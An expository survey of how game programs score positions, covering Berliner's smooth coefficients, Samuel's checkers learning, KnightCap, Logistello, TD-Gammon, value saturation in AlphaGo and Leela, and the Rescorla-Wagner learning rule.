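Berliner called the second danger the suicide construction. Suppose a program has to minimise suffering, which the programmer defines as

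S = I × D

where I is the intensity of pain and D is its duration. People understand that the aim is to reduce both. But if the pain is severe and hard to relieve, the easiest way to reduce the product is to end the patient's life, which sets D to zero. A separate bonus for staying alive may not prevent this. With both variables at 50, ending the patient's life removes 2,500 points of suffering, so a bonus of 1,000 is not enough.

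A penalty meant to make a chess program protect its weak pawns can instead reward giving them away. Suppose the program subtracts from its evaluation 0.3 times the number of its weak pawns times the number of enemy pieces attacking that side of the board. With three weak pawns and four attackers, the penalty is 3.6. Losing one of the pawns lowers the evaluation by 1 but reduces the penalty to 2.4, so the program gains 0.2 by letting the opponent take it.

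### Smooth, slowly changing coefficients

Berliner's remedy was a method he called SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients. The evaluation function still has the form of a sum,

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

but each A can change with the situation. An application coefficient is a quantity that changes only slowly from move to move, such as the stage of the game. Berliner found that a game might have dozens of useful features F but needed only about six of these coefficients. For chess he suggested the stage of the game, how far ahead the winning side is, and how easily it can convert its lead into a win.

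In the rook example, the king's bonus could fall linearly from +0.5 with all 78 points of material on the board to −0.5 with none. Exchanging rooks would then lower the bonus by 10/78, or about 0.13, instead of 1.0. The drop would be the same however much material was left, so the program would have no boundary to avoid. Berliner reported that the exact shape of the transition made little difference.

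One remedy for the suicide construction is to fix one of the variables at its value in the current position and not recalculate it during the search. If the chess program holds its count of weak pawns at three, losing a weak pawn during the search no longer reduces the penalty. The drawback is that repairing one does not reduce the penalty either, until the program recounts at the next move.

Application coefficients can also make a subgoal fade as the program achieves it. Berliner represented the value Y of a goal as a rounded hill, where X is the distance from the top and C is a constant:

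X² + AY² = C²

The hill is a semicircle of height C when A is 1, and half as high when A is 4. The coefficient A increases as the program nears the top, so the goal loses value and the program turns to other goals. Here too, A has to depend on the position where the search starts. If the program recalculated A for every position it considered, the top would always look low, and the climb would never seem worthwhile. A constant weight doesn't reduce the goal's value near the top, so a program may go on defending a feature that has already served its purpose.

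### What the backgammon program showed

Berliner tested the method in backgammon because search helps very little there. A roll of two dice has 21 distinct results, and a player can usually play each in about 20 ways, so each ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400. His program therefore chose its moves almost entirely by evaluation.

BKG 8.0, the best version before SNAC, took about 30 months of work, and BKG 9.7 took about eight more months. Berliner reported that BKG 9.7 won 64 per cent of the points against BKG 8.0 in the 1979 tests. He considered even 60 per cent extreme in a game with so much luck. The later paper gives 62.1 per cent for games between the old program and versions 9.7 and 9.8.

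BKG 9.7 scored 66 per cent on problems from an instruction book, up from 45 per cent for BKG 8.0. Berliner had used the problems to tune BKG 8.0, which could attempt only 74 of the 77. BKG 9.7 attempted all 77 without such tuning, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

Berliner also added new backgammon knowledge during the eight months, so these tests do not isolate the effect of smooth coefficients. He argued that SNAC had made this possible by letting him add a term without creating new steps. He also reported that the program no longer made the occasional serious errors he had traced to the blemish effect.

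In July 1979 BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. A match that short depends heavily on the dice, but one of the program's moves shows how small differences in several features can settle a choice. The program had 28 legal moves and chose one that scored 687. The two moves that watching experts mentioned most often scored 672 and 667. In Berliner's comparison with the move that scored 672, the chosen move gained 46 points for containing an enemy piece and 16 for attack, but lost 14 for weakening the program's home board, 14 for defence, 13 for long-term position and 8 for safety.

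Defence contributed 246 of the 687 points and containment 177, far more than these differences. But most of those points were common to both moves, so the smaller differences decided the choice between them. The importance of each feature also depended on the situation. The program's secure defensive position reduced the weight of safety. Without that position, Berliner wrote, the safety term would have outweighed the attack.

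### When every path wins

A program can also find a win and still fail to make progress toward it, as in Samuel's checkers ending with two kings against one. In one form of learning, his program stored positions from its games along with their scores, so after enough games it would have recorded nearly all positions of this ending as wins. With every move tied, it could play on indefinitely without getting closer to the win.

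Samuel's remedy, which shrinks the size of a score slightly for each ply of distance, helps the program whether it is winning or losing. Suppose a win scores 100, a loss scores −100, and each ply of distance takes 1 off the size of the score. A win five plies away scores 95 and one nine plies away scores 91, so the program takes the shorter path. Losses at the same distances score −95 and −91, so it takes the longer path, which gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake. Samuel called this a sense of direction and wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not handled it properly.

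The fix works because the program can count the plies to each result. A value function that returns 0.99 for every position does not provide that count, and a fixed-depth search would subtract the same amount from every score, leaving them tied.

### Saturation in a chess network

Value functions that estimate the chance of winning are especially prone to such ties, because a chance cannot exceed 100 per cent. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. They converted Stockfish's scores, which it gives in hundredths of a pawn, to winning chances with the formula

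win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × score))

In a level position, an extra pawn raises a player's winning chance from 50 to 59 per cent. For a player already ten pawns ahead, it raises the chance from 97.5 to 98.3 per cent. The networks learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals, or bins, a move's winning chance falls into. The top bin starts at about 99.2 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 13 pawns, so every move that leaves the player further ahead than that falls into the same bin.

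Forced checkmates also go into this bin. Stockfish outputs the number of moves to mate, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as 100 per cent, so their scores leave out the distance to the win, which Samuel's scores included.

Their largest network had 270 million parameters and played without search, choosing the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But in clearly won positions, the networks sometimes chose almost at random among winning moves. In one game against a person rated 2145, a smaller network could force mate in three with a knight check but played a different check that led to mate in five. That move still kept the win, but the network had no memory of its previous moves and might have switched to another plan on the next turn.

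Such delays can prevent a win. If each additional move carried a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, twenty of them would carry an 18 per cent chance of at least one. Ruoss and colleagues also had to guard against draws by threefold repetition, because the network received only the current position, with no record of earlier ones. They set the winning chance to 50 per cent for any move that would immediately cause such a draw.

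To finish won games, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish again. If the network's top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish preferred. The grandmaster rating therefore reflects some help from Stockfish in positions where the network's values no longer distinguish between moves. The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the lower rating: people tend to resign lost games while programs make their opponents finish them, programs punish the network's tactical errors more severely, and the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable.

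### AlphaGo's slack moves

In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, whatever the margin. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, chose its moves by the estimated chance of winning, so if it was far enough ahead, a move that gave up several points could be rated as highly as any other.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than its margin, and that it takes the path it rates as most certain. The games against Lee Sedol had all ended in resignation, so they had no final score.

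Hassabis's explanation implies that the program gives up points in return for safety. The same narrow win could also occur if the program gives up points for nothing, because its value estimate barely changes when it loses them.

At move 58 of the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. *Challenge Match*, by Fan, Gu and Zhou, calls the exchange foolish by human standards but notes that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning hardly changed. The estimate had been 56 per cent at move 26 and passed 70 per cent by move 68, so it was not saturated near 100 per cent. The dead stones also made a later attack at the bottom of the board work. The exchange was probably based on a judgement that AlphaGo had compensation for the stones, rather than being a slack move.

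Move 264, late in the same game, is a better candidate. AlphaGo made a play worth one point when another was worth 1.25. The estimate had already reached 92 per cent by move 144. The Go player Bill Spight raised this example in the forum discussion *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (Spight and Novack, 2017). He called it a misstep rather than a mistake, since it did not affect the result and may not have lost even a point. The same choice could have lost the game if the rest of the board had been arranged differently.

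In the same discussion, David Wu, who later created the Go program KataGo, argued that programs do sometimes give up points for no gain, and that Zen and other programs had lost some games this way. Suppose a program counts itself 10 points ahead but has misjudged a group of stones worth 6. It is really 4 points ahead. If it then gives away 5 points that it does not seem to need, it is 1 point behind, though neither error would have lost the game by itself.

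Programmers had found that maximising the chance of winning produced much stronger play than maximising the expected margin, so Wu did not recommend the latter. He also noted that giving up points loses a game only when the program wrongly judges that it doesn't need them, so programmers' time was better spent correcting its misjudgements than its endgame style.

Values can also become nearly equal when they are all close to zero. In the fourth game against Lee, which AlphaGo lost, its play deteriorated after its estimated chance of winning fell. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or future opportunities. When every line has almost no estimated chance of winning, the values barely favor a sound move over a hopeless threat. Like the pawn sacrifices in the horizon example, each threat also forces a reply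 and delays the consequences.

### Breaking ties on purpose

Programmers have dealt with saturation by adding a second quantity that still differs between winning moves. In the 2017 discussion, one participant suggested choosing the move with the larger margin whenever two moves had almost the same chance of winning. The extra points would protect against blind spots.

In a related approach, KataGo's search maximises a utility that consists mainly of the chance of winning, with a smaller term for the predicted score. Suppose two moves both have a winning chance of 0.98, but one keeps a lead of eight points and the other a lead of one. If each point adds 0.002 to the utility, the first move is ahead by 0.014, which is enough to break the tie but not to justify a move that lowers the chance of winning by 0.05. The score term has to stay small, or the program will risk losing games it is winning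 in order to win by more points.

KataGo's training also addresses the misjudgements themselves. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner. If the program loses a game because it misjudged one region, the errors in its ownership predictions show where that region is, which the result alone cannot do. In Wu's comparison runs, these extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even after the network had become strong.

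Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, had a reputation for playing aimlessly in won endgames. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reported that version 0.24.1 would sacrifice pieces for nothing, then play well and win when the game got close to the fifty-move limit. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Saturation would produce this pattern. As the limit approaches, the search starts to find draws after the aimless moves, so they no longer score the same as moves that make progress. In another thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match*, a participant described setups in which Leela started the game and Stockfish took over at a chosen point.

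The next version added a moves-left head, an extra network output that predicts how long the game will last. One intended use was to help the engine take shorter routes to a win, reducing what the developers called "shuffling" (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). They also hoped to use the head when generating training games, so that later networks would learn to make progress without it.

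Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a maximum bonus of 0.03 for this prediction. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the bonus applies only when the score is above 0.80 or below −0.80. Like Samuel's fix, the bonus favours shorter games when Leela is winning and longer ones when it is losing. Samuel's program counted the plies to a known result, while Leela's network uses the position to estimate how far away the end of the game is. This estimate is itself a learned feature and can be wrong, but the 0.03 maximum limits the effect of an error.

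### Current engines

The strongest chess engines combine search with neural evaluation, and the search corrects many of the evaluation's errors. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 rating points over version 17 in its developers' tests. Leela Chess Zero is evidently also one of the strongest engines, despite its aimless play in won positions. It reached the season 26 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2024, where it won 17 games against Stockfish, lost 31 and drew 52.

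In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) measured how often Leela plays a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested version 0.27 on about 20.7 million endgame positions with three or four pieces, for which databases give the outcome of perfect play. A strong network choosing moves directly from its policy made such a mistake in about one position in 435. With a search of 400 simulated lines per move, the rate fell to about one in 29,000, and there were no mistakes in three-piece endings.

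Some of the remaining errors came from the value function. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew, but the network gave the drawing move the highest value. The search switched from that move to a winning one only after about 12,000 simulations.

These counts do not include shuffling, because Haque and colleagues treated a move as correct if it preserved the outcome, however much it delayed the win. They did not determine how often Leela moves further from checkmate in a won position, or how often this would lead to a draw under the fifty-move rule.

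## Game programs that learned their own feature weights

Shannon and Berliner chose their weights by hand and could explain each one. When a program learns its weights, we have to explain them by how it was trained: which features it could measure, what counted as an improvement, and which opponents it played. Samuel's checkers program is the earliest example here, and Samuel described its training in unusual detail.

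### How Samuel's program learned

Besides the piece count, Samuel gave the program 38 candidate terms. Twenty-seven measured a single property, such as control of the centre or the number of gaps between pieces, and the rest combined two properties. The program used 16 terms at a time and held the other 22 in reserve. It started with no information about which terms mattered or whether more of a property was good or bad.

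For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel added this drastic step because a learner that makes only small changes can get stuck with weights that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist.

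Alpha learned by comparing the score it had saved for the position at its previous move with the score its search now returned. Samuel called the change from the saved score to the new one delta. When delta was positive, terms that had contributed positively to the saved score should have had more weight, and terms that had contributed negatively should have had less.

The program did not change the weights directly. For each term, it kept a running correlation C between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta:

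C ← C + (±1 − C) / N

The program used +1 when the signs agreed and −1 when they differed. N was roughly the number of times the term had been in use, but never less than 16 or more than 256. A new term started with C at 0, so one agreement raised it only to about 0.06. Without the minimum, a single lucky move would have raised it to 1, a perfect correlation. The maximum kept recent games from losing all influence.

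The term with the highest correlation got the largest weight, and the others got smaller weights according to their correlations. If a correlation became negative, the program reversed the term's sign. It doubled the correction when delta included a change in pieces and quadrupled it when a win or loss looked almost certain, so a term's weight depended heavily on what happened around captures.

After each move, the program marked the active term with the lowest correlation. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it. On average, the program replaced a term every eight moves, and a rejected term became active again after 176 moves.

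This procedure evaluated each term separately, so two overlapping terms could both be credited for the same improvement. Samuel knew that his list was redundant and would have preferred independent terms, but apparently nobody knew enough about checkers to define them. He added a duplicate of one term, which counted squares where a player could force an exchange, to test how much a term's success depended on when it happened to enter the formula. Neither copy was among the 12 leading terms after 42 games of his later tests.

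### The first 28 games

Samuel started with an arbitrary set of 16 terms, all with equal weights. Over 28 games, the program learned to play reasonably well, but the term it weighted most heavily kept changing.

| Games | Changes of leading term | Terms involved | Alpha's wins and losses | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | at least 14 | 10 | 3–4 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | at least 8 | 5 | 6–1 | improving, still rather bad |
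| 15–21 | 8 | 5 | 5–2 | "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | at least 4 | 3 | 2–5 | better than average |

Alpha's results do not measure its strength, because Beta adopted Alpha's improvements. Alpha lost most of its last seven games, although people who played the program found it stronger than before.

At least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program had gone from rewarding a property most heavily to penalizing it most heavily, or the reverse. For each of these terms, at least one of the signs must have been wrong for the positions the program was playing, unless the property's effect had also reversed.

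The program improved anyway. The piece term and the search, which did not depend on these weights, probably prevented many of the worst moves. But both were there from the first game, when play was very poor, so some of the learned weights must also have helped. A program's improvement is therefore weak evidence that any particular weight is right. Samuel concluded that the program learned surprisingly fast but erratically.

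### Four repairs

Samuel traced some of this instability to four faults.

Bad play by the opponent often misled the program. If Beta carelessly let Alpha win a man, Alpha's score rose, and the terms that had favoured Alpha's earlier position got credit for Beta's mistake. Samuel therefore changed the program so that when delta was positive, it corrected only the terms that were opposite in sign to the overall score, such as the negative terms in a positive score. When delta was negative, it still corrected every term that had contributed.

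New terms also ranked highest on too little evidence. Samuel replaced terms less often, one every 32 moves instead of one every eight, so there was more time to tell whether a term's early success was luck.

A subtler fault was in how the program assigned credit. To avoid reacting to trivial changes, it ignored any delta below a minimum size. But a player often prepares an attack over several quiet moves that each barely change the score. The program skipped those moves and gave all the credit to the position just before the spectacular move. Samuel let the span between the two scores grow until delta passed the minimum, then applied the correction to the position at the start of the span. He acknowledged that this could assign credit too early. To make the starting score more accurate, he had the program calculate it with a short search.

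Finally, Beta could adopt bad weights from Alpha after Alpha won a single game by luck. Alpha might also gain an advantage early in a game and still win even though its weights deteriorated afterward. Samuel changed the rule so that Beta adopted Alpha's weights only after Alpha won a majority of games.

In the first 28 games after these repairs, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. Samuel described the new program as extremely stable, though perhaps a little slower to learn at first. The results are not strictly comparable. Beta now updated less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled its updates in some tests, so Alpha may have faced a weaker opponent. Samuel also chose the starting terms from those that had done well in the first series and made all four changes at once, so the tests cannot show how much each change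 helped.

His method strongly favoured the leading terms. In the weights he published after 42 games, the top term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2¹⁸, while the twelfth had a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of 2⁴. A correlation 4.5 times as high therefore produced a weight more than 16,000 times as large, and the lower terms could do little except break ties left by the higher ones.

The leading term combined mobility with control of the centre, and the second was control of the centre by kings. The simple terms for mobility and for control of the centre by ordinary men had been discarded after hundreds of adjustments each. Perhaps holding the centre helped only in some positions, depending on which side had more freedom to move, and a term with one fixed weight could not represent that.

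In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that this kind of learning was fast but soon reached a plateau. He blamed the plateau on the human-written list of features, and he also listed the weighted sum among the program's defects. His new version grouped the features into small sets and used a table to look up a value for each combination of features in a set. It also learned from the recorded games of masters. Samuel considered the new method much better, but the program still could not beat the best players. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won four games against it by mail and drew one hurried game over the board.

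### A count of the squares

Samuel's program adjusted itself to make each score agree with the score a few moves later. In a footnote to his 1959 paper, he pointed out that this could fail because the program might keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. Its earlier and later scores would then always agree, so delta, the difference between them, would always be zero. The program would never correct itself, even though its scores would not distinguish good moves from bad ones.

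In terms of Christensen and Korf's theorem, the count of squares is constant along best play but does not give the result when the game ends. Samuel remedied this by forcing the program to include the piece term, with a sign and weight that learning could not change. Captures then changed the score whatever the other weights were, so the other terms could have a high correlation only if they predicted those changes.

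This remedy made the other terms depend on the piece count. Their weights were mostly tuned to predict gains in pieces, which is not quite the same as predicting wins. A property that often led to winning a piece but left the player in a bad position afterwards could still get a high weight. The result of the game affected learning mainly through the decision whether Beta should adopt Alpha's weights.

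Later programs usually compared the last estimate in each game with the actual result. This comparison also rules out the count of squares as a score, because a constant cannot match both wins and losses.

### Chess values that fit a weak player

Samuel fixed the values of the pieces, but Christensen and Korf had a chess program learn them. They used the constancy condition from their theorem to adjust the weights so that a position's material score would agree with the score a search returned. The program arrived at 8 for a queen, 4 for a rook, 4 for a bishop, 3 for a knight and 2 for a pawn. Shannon's values, in the same order, were 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1.

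The learned values put the pieces in a sensible order, except that the rook's value is no higher than the bishop's. Christensen and Korf attributed the rook's low value to the program's weak endgame play. Rooks are most powerful late in the game, when few pieces block their lines. A program that plays endgames badly gets less out of its rooks, so a low value can be accurate for that program but wrong for a better player.

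The error affects which trades the program accepts. Giving up a rook for a bishop and a pawn gains 2 points under the learned values, where a pawn is worth 2, but loses 1 point under Shannon's values, where a pawn is worth 1. A program that makes this trade will also reach fewer endgames with rooks, which could make it harder to learn what rooks are worth.

### KnightCap on the internet

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, trained KnightCap, a chess program with a linear evaluation function, against people and other programs on an internet chess server. They set the initial piece values to 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen, and every positional weight to zero.

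Their method adapts temporal-difference learning to programs that search. KnightCap's score for a position comes from the position at the end of the best line it has found, so the features of that later position are the ones that produced the score. The method therefore adjusts their weights. Leaving out a step that squeezes scores into the range from −1 to 1, the change to the weight of feature i for one move is

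α fᵢ(leaf) × [d₁ + λd₂ + λ²d₃ + …]

Here "leaf" is the position at the end of the best line, and each d is the change in score from one of KnightCap's later turns to the next. The number λ determines how much later changes count. Baxter and colleagues set it to 0.7, based on how long a mistake usually takes to have an effect, so a change three turns after the first counts about a third as much.

KnightCap was rated 1650 after 25 games without learning. With learning switched on, it reached 2150, about the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. By the usual rating formula, a player should score about 95 per cent against an opponent rated 500 points lower. Two repeats reached a similar level, although one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program had less memory for much of the run.

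One reason KnightCap played much better after only a few games is that it started with all positional weights at zero, so it could not distinguish between the many positions with equal material. Baxter and colleagues noted that even small changes to those weights could completely reorder such positions.

The starting values of the pieces also mattered. In another run, every weight, including the queen's, started at the value of a pawn. That version began with a rating of about 1250 and had gained only 300 points after more than 1,000 games. It might have caught up eventually, but starting with good values for the most important features made the rest much easier to learn.

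Like Samuel, Baxter and colleagues did not want their program, KnightCap, to learn from gains that came from its opponents' blunders. If the score rose after a move that KnightCap had not predicted, they set the change to zero. They left decreases unchanged, since KnightCap had probably made a mistake. They later tried ignoring unexpected gains only against lower-rated opponents, because they thought anticipating a stronger player's blunders was a useful skill. They could not tell whether this made a difference.

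KnightCap later had 1,468 features, with separate weights for four stages of the game. It could therefore learn different bonuses for castling in the opening and in the endgame. It also had separate weights for attacks on its own king and on the opponent's, so it could learn to play cautiously or aggressively. Many of these features were closely related, such as the 64 values for a rook, one for each square of the board.

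The learned weights played perhaps 50 to 100 rating points better than a set Baxter and colleagues wrote by hand. Starting from the hand-written weights and then learning may have worked better still. Some important features, such as a pawn that nothing can stop from becoming a queen, rarely appear in the positions KnightCap learns from, so their weights can take a very long time to reach the proper size if they start at zero. A low learned weight may therefore mean only that the program has hardly ever encountered the feature.

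Faster programs that searched more deeply still beat KnightCap easily. Baxter and colleagues doubted that better weights could fix this, because the evaluation function would have to predict tactics without calculating them.

### Logistello's overlapping patterns

The Othello program Logistello beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in August 1997. It evaluated positions by looking up patterns of squares in tables instead of scoring named properties such as mobility. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (2000) describes how Buro fitted the table entries.

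A pattern might be one edge of the board. Each of its eight squares can be empty, black or white, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible arrangements, and each can have its own weight. Other patterns covered corners, diagonals and rows. To evaluate a position, the program looked up the current arrangement of every pattern and added the weights. It used a separate set of weights for each of 13 stages of the game, about 1.2 million weights in total. Buro fitted them by least squares to several million positions from self-play. The target for each position was its value under best play or an approximation of it.

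The patterns overlap a great deal. A corner square belongs to six of them: two edges, two five-by-two blocks, a three-by-three block and a long diagonal. Holding a corner is very valuable in Othello, so arrangements with a held corner tend to do well in all six patterns. If a program estimates the value of each arrangement separately, it may count the same corner six times.

An earlier version of Logistello had this fault. It estimated the value of each arrangement independently, then assigned one weight to each whole pattern. These weights could reduce a pattern's influence but could not correct the values of individual arrangements. That version also gave considerable weight to separate mobility features. Buro thought this partly compensated for the correlations it had ignored, since the row and diagonal patterns could already represent mobility.

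For the newer version, Buro fitted all the weights together, using the same patterns and training positions as the old one, and removed the mobility features. In 140-game matches between the two versions, with both searching to the same depth, the old one scored 26 to 35 per cent. Buro estimated that the improvement was equivalent to searching about two plies deeper, or to using a computer ten times as fast.

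This is unusually direct evidence that a feature with a large weight may still be dispensable. Mobility had a high weight in the old version, yet the new version played much better without an explicit mobility feature. Mobility still matters in Othello, but the fitted patterns evidently contained enough information about it for their weights to account for its value.

An arrangement that occurs only a few times in the training positions gets a weight that mostly reflects chance, even when the weights are fitted together. Buro therefore considered how often an arrangement occurred when deciding whether to include it.

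### TD-Gammon's own features

Samuel, Baxter and colleagues, and Buro all decided what their programs could measure. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon network that could form its own features. In the first experiments, its input was little more than the number of pieces each side had at each location. The hidden units in its middle layer served as features. The network learned by temporal differences from games against itself, starting with random weights.

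After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played at a strong intermediate level. Tesauro examined the weights leading into the hidden units and found patterns across the game board that roughly matched features a programmer might consider useful. These patterns show that the network had found regularities in the game, but their resemblance to familiar features does not establish how the network used them.

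The network learned simple rules first. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit opposing pieces, avoid leaving its own pieces exposed, and make points, which means occupying a location with two or more pieces. Tesauro noted that a weighted sum of the inputs can express all of these rules. At this stage, the 7 point, a location just outside a player's home area, had the same value whatever else was on the board.

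Later, the network learned that this value depends on the position. Early on, the 7 point is useful for blocking the opponent and as a landing place for pieces on their way home. Once all the other pieces are home, it becomes a liability, because a player who still has pieces there is behind in bringing them in. A single fixed weight would be wrong in one of these situations.

Tesauro then added hand-made features from his earlier program Neurogammon to create TD-Gammon. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost only one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. The later version had much more training and also searched two plies, so its better result does not come from the learned features alone.

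Unlike Samuel's program, the network had no fixed intermediate goal such as a lead in pieces. Backgammon made this practical because even random players eventually finish a game. Pieces move backwards only when an opponent hits them, and the dice break up cycles. The network therefore always received a result to learn from, although its first games could last thousands of moves.

### Good predictions and good moves

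A network can estimate the chances of winning accurately and still choose the worse move. Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992) gives an example with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 is off by at most 0.004, but it picks the worse move. Another network picks the better move even though its estimates, 0.719 and 0.621, are far too low.

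TD-Gammon resembled the second network. Its estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, while good play requires much finer distinctions. But the moves available on a turn lead to similar positions, so the network tended to make about the same error for all of them, and these errors cancelled out when it compared the moves.

Tesauro also found that networks could get better at predicting the outcome during training while getting worse at choosing moves. He trained networks on the last phase of backgammon, when both sides are only taking their pieces off the board. A table gives the exact chance of winning in these positions, so he could check both the predictions and the moves. The prediction error fell throughout training, but the share of correct moves on 210 test positions usually peaked after several tens of thousands of games and then declined.

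He suggested two possible reasons. One was that training reduced prediction error, which is not the same as choosing the best move. The other was that the test positions came from games Tesauro had played himself, so they may have differed from the training positions. The experiment did not separate these explanations, but it showed that a lower prediction error does not guarantee better choices.

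### Self-play, varied opponents and expert games

Baxter and colleagues tested self-play by training another copy of KnightCap with the same starting weights. It played 600 games against itself, about twice as many as the original had needed on the internet. The two versions then played 100 games against each other with their weights fixed, and the self-trained version scored 11 per cent.

KnightCap's self-play had little variety because chess has no dice, and a program that always picks its highest-scoring move tends to play similar games. Opponents on the internet forced it into positions that it misjudged and would not have reached in self-play. They also tended to be close to its level, so it faced stronger ones as it improved. The match cannot separate the effect of variety from that of gradually stronger opponents.

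Self-play can work in chess if the program has less to learn and its games vary more. Baxter and colleagues mention an experiment by Beal and Smith in which a program played some random moves and learned only piece values. It reached sensible values after about 2,000 games. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* also describes choosing moves partly at random, because Go has no dice to make the learner explore.

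In backgammon, the dice provide this variety. Tesauro thought they were an important reason for TD-Gammon's success. He warned that without such randomness, a program might settle on "some horrible strategy" that worked only against itself. Samuel's experience was consistent with this, since he had made several relatively unsuccessful attempts to have one program learn from both sides of a game before he separated Alpha from Beta.

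Learning from expert games avoids the problem of a weak teacher, but the program can inherit the experts' mistakes. Tesauro could compare this approach with self-play because he had trained Neurogammon on expert games with hand-made features. The self-taught network with 40 hidden units roughly matched Neurogammon using only the raw board. On simpler racing positions, networks trained on about 3,100 expert choices agreed with the expert's preferred moves slightly more often than self-taught networks did. But Tesauro was the expert for the test positions, and he acknowledged that the test favoured networks that could learn an expert's habits.

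One opening move shows what a learner may gain by not copying experts. For about 30 years, nearly all strong players had played certain opening rolls by moving a piece to their 5 point, risking an easy hit for the chance to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost pieces. To compare the moves, it played each resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice, and its own move did better. The test was not independent because TD-Gammon played both sides, but some leading players then used the move successfully in tournaments. By 1995 it had almost entirely replaced the old one.

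Logistello also learned from self-play, in a game without dice, and became stronger than any human player. It trained on millions of positions whose target values came from best play or an approximation to it, whereas KnightCap had 600 games and corrected each estimate mostly towards its own later estimates. Logistello's style of play still determined which positions it learned from, but a mistake later in a game did not necessarily affect the target values of earlier positions.

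## How learning separates reliable features from unreliable ones

Samuel's program assessed each term separately, whereas KnightCap and TD-Gammon corrected all their weights using a single error, the difference between the whole prediction and what followed. Sharing an error makes features compete, because once some of them fully predict a result, the error is zero and the weights of the others don't change.

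### Competition for a shared error

Psychologists call this rule the Rescorla-Wagner model. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed it in 1972 to describe how animals learn which cues come before food or a shock:

Δwᵢ = α xᵢ (r − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent, wᵢ is its weight, r is the outcome and α is the step size. Braun (2020), in *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, writes the sum as v = w · u, where v is the total reward the animal expects given everything it observes. Temporal-difference learning with a linear value function has the same form, with r replaced by the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

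The classic evidence for competition is blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin found in rats in the late 1960s. He played a noise before a shock until the rats feared the noise, then presented a light together with the noise, followed by the same shock. When he later presented the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it, although a shock had followed it every time in training. Rats trained only with the two cues together did fear the light. According to Pearce and Hall (1980), Kamin's explanation was that a shock has no effect on learning when a cue already fully associated with it is present.

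The rule gives the same result. If the shock counts as 1 and α is 0.2, each trial with the noise removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the noise has a weight of 0.988 after 20 trials. When the light is added, the two cues share the remaining error of 0.012 equally, and the light ends up with a weight of 0.006. For rats that start with both cues, each cue ends up with a weight of 0.5. In the same way, an exact piece count takes weight away from a centre feature that has no effect of its own.

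Wagner and colleagues (1968) showed that the value of a cue can depend on more than how often food follows it. They presented animals with a cue X on every trial, together with either A or B, and gave food on half the trials. For one group, food always followed A and X and never followed B and X. For the other group, food followed each pair half the time. When X was then presented alone, the second group responded to it more strongly. If the animals had only tracked how often food followed X, both groups would have responded equally.

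The rule with a single α does not predict this result, known as relative validity, even though the result fits the idea of competition. Every change to w_A or w_B comes with an equal change to w_X, so if the weights start at zero, w_X = w_A + w_B. In the first group, learning stops when w_A + w_X = 1 and w_B + w_X = 0. Adding these equations gives 3w_X = 1, so w_X ends at 1/3. In the second group, both sums average 1/2, which again gives w_X = 1/3.

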